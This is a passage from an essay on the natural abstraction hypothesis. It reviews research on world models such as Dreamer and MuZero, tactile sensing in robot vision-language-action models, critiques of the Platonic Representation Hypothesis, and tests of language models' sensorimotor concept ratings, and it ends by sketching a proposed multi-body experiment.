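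So training can add close-range detail that image prediction drops. Reward doesn't explain the difference, because both versions also learned to predict reward, and predicting reward hadn't been enough to make DreamerV3 keep the small target. The problem is a loss that weighs things by how much of the picture they cover, rather than prediction in general. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) describes a network that learns codes informative about future patches of the image without generating the image. With natural video in the background, it did substantially better than Dreamer on every task.

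Rewards can be a poor guide when they are rare. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) warns that bisimulation methods may then treat all states as equivalent and encode them identically. An apprentice who tried random keys in locks with 7,776 possible codes would almost always get nothing. If she judged the locks only by the rewards she had seen, she would conclude that they were all alike and discard the 12.9 bits she needed. Predicting something besides reward would preserve those distinctions until she needed them.

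Reconstruction also used to have an advantage in rich worlds. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) reports that earlier methods without reconstruction did worse on Crafter, a survival game with many kinds of objects and goals. Its own method predicts codes instead of pixels and matches Dreamer on the game. This closes the gap, but it isn't evidence that discarding more would help an agent with many things to do.

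### The habits built into MuZero's model

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, learns a model that predicts only rewards, the values of positions and which moves its own search will favour, without reconstructing its observations. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a series of moves with the actual rewards.

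When an agent followed its own strategy, its model's predictions were nearly perfect one or two moves ahead and got steadily worse up to the test's limit of ten moves, or five in Breakout. The researchers also checked every possible series of eight moves with the pole and four moves in the other two games. The less likely an agent was to make a series of moves, the worse its model predicted the result. With the pole and the spacecraft, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate predictions for the better strategies that the same agents learned later.

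This matters when an agent plans. MuZero's search normally concentrates on moves the agent already favours. When He and colleagues removed that preference, along with the learned estimates of how good each final position was, planning failed completely with the spacecraft and in Breakout. It worked to some extent with the pole, but much less well than planning with the true rules. MuZero's model therefore depends on how the agent usually acts as well as on its goal, so two agents with the same rewards might well have accurate models of different parts of a game.

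The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to programs with extra training objectives, and later designers added some. EfficientZero, for example, also learns to predict its own next code, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) found that the objective itself doesn't always lead to the correct model and values, even when training succeeds, and they proposed corrections.

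The lever with two rooms shows how an objective of this sort can go wrong. Suppose the training penalty is the squared difference between the value of a room drawn from the model and the value of the room the lever actually opened. A correct model draws the same room half the time and is off by 10 the other half, so its average penalty is 50. The false model with the green room is always off by 5, so its penalty is only 25, and training would favor it over the correct model.

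### Features from video on a robot arm

Robots raise the question, left open by these simulations, of whether a camera picks up enough information. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a network from Meta that learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the codes of missing parts of each clip, without being given a task or a reward. The researchers then froze its encoder and trained a second network on under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict how the codes would change when the arm moved.

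To reach for something, the system predicts the results of several sequences of movements and picks the one that should end closest to a picture of the goal. It makes the first movement, takes a new camera image and plans again. The system used one ordinary camera and was tested in laboratories that were not in the robot recordings. It brought the hand to within 4 centimetres of the goal in all three reaching tests that the paper illustrates.

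The encoder learned from people's videos, without a body of its own, and its features still transferred to a robot arm, which is good evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The second network supplied what was specific to the robot, including the position of its hand. An error of 4 centimetres is small enough for reaching towards a cup but much too large for putting a key in a lock. The paper also compares the system with two others. All three reached well, but the differences between them were clearer when they had to grip and carry things.

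### What touch adds

A camera may not show how hard a gripper is squeezing, and the gripper's fingers often hide where they touch the object. Touch sensors can measure pressure, sideways force, the local shape of a surface and the first signs of slipping, according to *TacVLA* (2026). Researchers have begun adding touch readings to vision-language-action models, which learn, mostly from demonstrations, to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

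*ForeTac-VLA* (2026) compares versions of one such model on the same four tasks, with 20 trials of each.

| Version | Successes out of 80 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without touch | 47 | 58.75% |
| Touch simply added to the input | 55 | 68.75% |
| Touch and vision combined by an attention mechanism | 64 | 80% |
| The same, also trained to forecast touch | 65 | 81.25% |

The first step added eight successes, which could easily be luck. The rise from 47 to 64 is much harder to attribute to chance, but about half of it came from changing how the network combined touch with vision, after the sensors were in place. Forecasting added one success.

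Other comparisons also show that a network can have information without using it well. In *SimpleTouch* (2026), a new design succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 45.2 per cent for the best earlier model that had touch sensors but no large-scale pretraining with them. In *VT-WAM* (2026), a robot wiping a vase had working touch sensors, but the part of its network that chose movements still relied mainly on vision. After the researchers trained the network to attend to touch during contact, the robot could detect that it had lost the surface and press down again. The robot also did better when it could follow touch throughout the movement instead of only at the start, as the theory of feedback control would predict, because a reading taken before a slip can't be used to correct it.

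*VTAM* (2026) suggests that prediction can help a network use such detail. Feeding touch features directly into the part that chose actions failed on every task tested. First training the model to predict future camera images and touch signals improved success on most tasks. The finished system averaged 83.4 per cent on eight simulated tasks, comparable to models trained on more than 30,000 hours of largely visual and tactile robot data. Predicting touch means predicting close-range detail, so these results fit poorly with a simple contrast in which prediction keeps what is far away and action keeps what is near.

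The touch and film experiments test different influences on what a network keeps. Freed and colleagues gave two versions of one network the same pixels but different tasks, while the touch researchers changed which information reached the network. By the data processing inequality, a code computed from images alone can't contain information about a slip that the camera didn't record, whatever the training objective. With the sensors fixed, training for reward mostly removes detail, though a better objective can preserve a small target that a pixel loss would discard. To gain detail that never reaches the camera, a robot needs another sensor and training that makes it use the readings.

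Comparisons between "vision" and "touch" probably understate how much robots depend on close-range information. The vision-only model in *CoTacWAM* (2026) receives images from cameras on the robot's head and wrist, along with readings of the robot's own position. A wrist camera captures the gap between a key and a keyhole from a few centimetres away, so removing the touch sensors still leaves the model with detail from near the hand. A fairer test of what a distant observer could know would remove the wrist camera too.

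Success rates also can't show whether a robot has acquired a concept of slipping or only a reflex, like D.F.'s ability to post a card she couldn't describe. Researchers could test this by looking for a signal in the network that represents slipping for bottles, cans and cloths alike, then checking whether the robot uses it to plan a firmer grip before touching something new.

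## What the convergence of neural networks does and does not show

Finding that one robot has an internal signal for slipping wouldn't show that other machines have the same signal. To look for shared concepts, researchers give the same inputs to separately trained networks and compare how the networks encode them. They often find similarities. This is called representation convergence, and it looks like direct evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

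*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of this kind, that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a street and a sentence about it are like two shadows of that street, and a good enough network should be able to learn the same facts from either.

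### Who is near whom

A network encodes each input as a list of numbers. Nobody can compare two networks' lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and order. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each input, they found the k other inputs that each network encodes most similarly, and counted how many appear in both sets:

score = average over all inputs of (shared neighbours / k)

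Suppose k is 2 and one input is a captioned photograph of an oak. A vision network, given only the photographs, might place the oak nearest to a maple and a church tower. A language network, given only the captions, might place it nearest to a maple and an acorn. The two networks have one of the two neighbours in common, so the oak scores 0.5.

Among 78 vision networks, those that did well at more visual tasks also agreed more with one another. Language networks that predicted text better agreed more with vision networks about captioned pictures from Wikipedia. But the scores between language and vision networks reached only 0.16 out of 1. The scores compared ten neighbours for each of 1,024 pictures, so at 0.16 two networks shared 1.6 of the ten on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement.

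They expect agreement to grow because a network that must do many tasks has fewer suitable encodings to choose from. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best encoding, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. For an idealised world, they give a proof. It covers networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Such a network's measure of the similarity between a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

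log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If lightning and thunder each occur in one minute out of 1,000, and occur together in one minute out of 2,000, they coincide 500 times as often as they would by chance. A network trained on pictures of these events and another trained on words for them would both arrive at that ratio if every event has its own picture and its own word.

The tenant's lock breaks this condition, because the front door looks the same in a photograph whichever of the 7,776 codes is set. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that networks with different inputs can agree only up to a level set by the information those inputs share. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. They add that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence. It has no standard way of representing the state of the world, and slow, expensive hardware limits its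 data. Narrow systems, such as a protein-structure predictor and a lane-keeping system for cars, might also have little in common.

### Agreement after better controls

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores can rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One reason is that the chance level of many measures grows with the length of the codes. Another is that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with four layers each offer 16 chances of a lucky match, while networks with 24 and 32 layers offer 768.

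To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures were no longer paired with their own captions, and found the best match again. They repeated this many times and counted only agreement above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence disappeared in measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs at once. Networks were still similar in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

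You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score depends only on which inputs are close together, while the other measures also depend on distances. For each network, they therefore connected all the inputs with the set of links that had the smallest total length, then counted the links that two networks shared. Agreement on these links passed the shuffling test and generally grew with the capacity of the models, so convergence isn't only local.

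Agreement weakened when You and colleagues also required the lengths of the links to match. But some of their requirements were very strict. In the middle setting, a mismatch of 1 per cent reduces a link's weight to 0.37, and one of 10 per cent reduces it almost to zero. Two networks could fail this test even if their distances roughly matched.

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1 per cent, which is a fairly large neighbourhood. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore used a larger collection of pictures. In a small collection, two networks may agree about a photograph of a car because there are hardly any other cars. When there are more cars, the vision network's nearest match can be a car seen from the same angle, while the language network's is a caption about the same model of car.

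| Captioned pictures to choose from | Score for the ten nearest | Score for the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of networks that both used images, or both used text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection doesn't explain the fall in agreement between vision and language. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten, that agreement stayed steady. Vision and language networks share broad categories such as "car", but overlap much less in which cars they represent as most alike.

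Vision and language networks do show some finer agreement. In a test with photographs from 1,000 categories and long captions, they agreed about the arrangement within each category 77 to 85 per cent as much as vision networks agreed with one another. Lengthening the captions beyond 100 to 250 words improved agreement only slightly. The upward trend that Huh and colleagues reported also levelled off when Koepke and colleagues ranked recent language models by their reasoning and knowledge.

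*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) adds a control that shuffling can't provide by comparing trained language models with untrained ones. On a common similarity measure, models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. Two untrained networks that receive the same sentences can preserve some of the resemblances between those sentences, so part of the agreement comes from the inputs and the design of the networks. This probably matters less for pictures and captions, which don't resemble each other to begin with.

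*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026) provides more favourable evidence by comparing what codes do to a network's output. For each word, it finds the change in a network's code that most increases the network's tendency to produce it. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly lines up these directions between language and vision models. A rotation leaves distances and angles unchanged, so this is a stronger kind of agreement than shared neighbours. The researchers also took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's code for one region of an image. The vision-language model then reported a different object in that region.

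This is impressive evidence that networks share concepts that have names. But the comparison goes word by word, so it can't show whether networks also share distinctions that no word expresses.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similarity alone can't settle what an encoding represents. Two networks that group the same photographs of oaks might both be tracking oaks, or both parks. The paper recommends examining what systems do with their encodings. Changing an encoding and observing the output, as in the rotation experiment, partly answers this objection.

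### Photographs and sentences have already travelled

These tests are also limited by what a photograph records, which better statistics can't change. A camera records light that has travelled from an object to the lens. As with the robots' cameras, no training can recover what the photograph lacks. Vision networks commonly shrink a photograph to 224 pixels across. If a workbench two metres wide fills the picture, each pixel then covers about 9 millimetres. The grain of the wood and the heights of the pins in a lock are lost before the image reaches the network.

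Text is filtered further, since people write down only what they noticed, had words for and found worth passing on. A caption may mention that a cook is boiling sugar but will rarely describe how the syrup feels between her fingers.

When vision and language networks form similar representations of trees and cars, they are summarising information found in both images and text. This supports the claim that different learners extract similar summaries from information available at a distance. But these networks receive no other kind of information, so they can't test the disputed claim that agents with hands also rely mainly on such summaries. The similarity therefore mainly tests the least disputed part of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

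The cars in *Back into Plato's Cave* fit this explanation. A picture and its caption usually both convey that something is a car. The picture also records the angle of view, which the caption seldom mentions, while the caption can name a model that is hard to recognise in the picture. Agreement falls as the test depends more on details that only one of the two conveys well.

The filter isn't perfect, because people also photograph cells through microscopes and write manuals for surgeons. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares models of molecules, materials and proteins that differ in their inputs, designs and training tasks. Their encodings are similar, and become more so as the models improve. The arrangement of atoms in a molecule is close-range detail, so this is good evidence for natural concepts at a very small scale. But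 scientists built all of these models to predict how matter behaves, so the similarity may come partly from that shared purpose, as with the two cooks who independently discover the soft-ball stage.

### What language models know about hands and feet

Text-only models make it possible to examine which parts of human concepts get into writing. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings from four language models. The human ratings came from two surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500, and covered 18 features:

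- *Non-sensory:* seven features, including how good or bad something is, how exciting it is, how large it is and how easy it is to imagine.
- *Sensory:* how strongly people experience it through touch, hearing, smell, sight, taste and sensations inside the body.
- *Motor:* how much they experience it through actions of the legs, arms, mouth, torso and head.

Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, had learned only from text. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. Each model received the same instructions as the people and gave its ratings four times. For each model and feature, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another.

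| Kind of feature | Comparisons | Comparisons in which the model did about as well as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 had all six successes on sensory and motor features. The decline was smoother in some analyses than in others. When Xu and colleagues compared how the ratings arranged the words as a whole, the two OpenAI models did only slightly worse on sensory than on non-sensory features, but much worse on motor ones. Google's two models did about equally badly on sensory and motor features.

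An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives correlations with the average human rating for some of the features:

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| Easy to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

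To estimate the effect of images, the researchers checked whether the features most closely related to sight had improved most. A feature's relation to sight accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement in the OpenAI pair and 26 per cent in the Google pair. We would expect this if pictures supply some of what text leaves out. But the companies have published little about how the models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images.

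The results fit the idea that text is a filter, since people write a lot about whether they like flowers and very little about how they use their arms to pick them. But the results are only indirect evidence about close-range detail, because a model doesn't need information about where to place a foot on a rung to answer that people experience ladders with their legs.

*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-4o-mini. Its correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.08 for sight to 0.51 for the hands. This model can also process images, so its low correlation for sight is a reason to doubt that images alone explain GPT-4's improvement. After further training on people's ratings of 2,358 words, the correlation exceeded 0.8 on seven of the eleven sensory and motor features.

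Text can therefore carry information about bodily experience if people write it down. But the model improved much less when Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers about the senses instead of ratings. Some of the original gap may come from how models handle rating tasks, and some of the improvement may be limited to those tasks.

A gap also appears when people and models describe things freely. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 language models, including the most advanced available, to repeat two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts. People often explain such concepts through bodily and emotional experience. The gap between the models' lists and people's was large and consistent. The researchers also found signals related to the senses and to inner states inside two smaller models, so the models may contain more of this information than they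 use in their lists.

### Shared data or a shared world

Some critics think the convergence of networks' representations reveals more about the training data than about the world. Nearly all of today's large networks have similar designs and learn from photographs, text and code that people produced at a human scale. Two networks trained on different collections of photographs may both learn to recognise faces because people like to photograph faces.

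The similar designs do seem to matter. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines networks that learn to predict the results of actions, starting from different ready-made vision networks. Those built on transformers, now the most common design, grew more alike during training, while one built on an older design remained dissimilar to them.

Defenders of convergence answer that narrow data produce narrow encodings. They would expect the differences to disappear if a capable network learned from satellite images, medical scans and protein structures as well as photographs. The argument about tasks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* supports them, since every added task rules out some encodings.

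The critics reply that even a collection of everything would reflect how people measured it, because people decided what satellites and scanners should record and at what resolution. They also regard physics as a patchwork of theories, so they doubt that broader data would lead to a single set of concepts.

This reply is only partly convincing. A scanner's readings can be accurate even though people chose what to scan, and any machine that used the scanner could learn the same facts. But more data can't make up for a variable that no instrument recorded. The game with 36 pixels also showed that agents with enough different goals may agree because they keep every detail, rather than because they share a summary.

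Researchers can test the shared-data explanation by training one kind of network on different data. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) did this with ordinary photographs, microscope images of cells and satellite images, using 10 million of each, to compare the resulting networks with human brains. This design varies the training images but not the actions available to the networks. Gröger and colleagues cite the paper among research that attributes convergence to shared data, network size and training objectives.

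*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that two systems encode things similarly to the extent that they can sense, understand and act on the same things. *Umwelt* is a German word that biologists use for the world as a particular animal experiences it. The hypothesis would explain both agreement and disagreement between systems, which is attractive but makes it hard to refute unless its supporters specify in advance which abilities matter.

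### Different bodies in one workshop

To separate these views, researchers could train very different agents in one simulated workshop with locks, damp clay and heavy crates. One kind of agent would control a crane, another a pair of hands, and a third a gripper a few millimetres wide. Each kind would have three agents, one for each of the same three goals, and all nine would learn from scratch through their own sensors. Of the 36 pairs of agents, nine would share a body, nine a goal and 18 neither.

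Because the experimenters wrote the simulation, they could calculate each object's far summary at a chosen distance and list the details that do not reach that distance. They would then show the agents one set of scenes that differ only in far summaries, such as where a crate stands, and another set that differ only in close-range detail, such as the dampness of the clay. They would measure agreement separately for each set, because in a combined score, agreement about the crates could hide disagreement about the clay. Untrained agents and shuffled scenes would provide controls.

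The views predict different results for the 18 pairs that share neither body nor goal:

| View | Agreement on far summaries | Agreement on close-range detail |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts summarise what matters far away | High | Low, because agents mostly discard it |
| There are natural concepts at every scale | High | High if both agents work at that scale |
| Concepts depend on bodies and goals | High only where both goals need them | Low, although each agent keeps a lot of it |
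| Shared data produce the agreement | Low unless the agents have similar experiences | Low unless the agents have similar experiences |

The experimenters would also have to measure how much close-range detail each agent keeps. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish agents that ignore the clay from agents that describe it differently. The result would be more relevant to the prediction that capable minds will have the same concepts than to the weaker claim that they draw their concepts from a common stock.

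Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, but a few studies have done parts of it. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a network to carry out instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a small grid world. It learned the meaning of the words only by imitating a program that performed the actions. They then compared the network's encodings of 108 instructions with those of language and vision-language models. Agreement with several of the models was between 0.70 and 0.73 on a score based on the 15 nearest instructions, where chance would give about 0.14.

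This is a striking result for a network that had never learned from ordinary text or captions. But every instruction combined one of six verb phrases with one of three objects and one of six colours, so any system that can tell these apart has most of the structure. The agent also picked up a key with a single command, and the keys in its world have no cuts. The experiment supports convergence on far summaries but does not test close-range detail.

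In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real robots to check whether scenes and instructions that a model encodes similarly also lead to similar movements of the robot's hand. Across 12 robot models, this agreement correlated at 0.72 with success at simulated tasks. They also scored eight vision-language models before anyone had trained them to control robots. Those scores correlated at 0.68 with later success, whereas skill at answering questions about pictures correlated at −0.15. A network can apparently describe scenes well without organising them in a way that helps a robot act.

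When Xie and colleagues scored models for two-armed robots using recordings of a one-armed robot, the correlation with success fell from 0.999 to 0.246. The body may well matter, but this comparison included only three models, too few to show it. The recorded movements also describe the hand's position and how far it is open, but not the forces on it, so they leave out most of what touch would add.

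Other researchers have trained single networks to control many robots. In *Collective Learning for Unified Robotic Manipulation via Predictive Dynamics Adaptation* (2026), the codes that summarise a situation cluster mainly by task, whichever robot is doing it. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), the codes for actions cluster by body. Two-legged, four-legged and six-legged robots form separate groups, which divide further by the number of knee joints. *CrossBFM* (2026) tried to infer the right codes for humanoid robots that its network had never controlled. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the inferred codes scored 0.59 to 0.63 for robots with a close relative in the training set, and 0.25 for a robot without one.

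This pattern resembles the division of labour between the tenant and her locksmith, who can both mean the same thing by "open the door" though the movements belong to only one of them. It doesn't show that separate minds would converge on the shared part, because in each study the designers built one system to serve all the robots. Learning methods may also be a source of difference, along with goals and bodies. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) found that agents in the same maze grouped its states differently when they learned by different methods.
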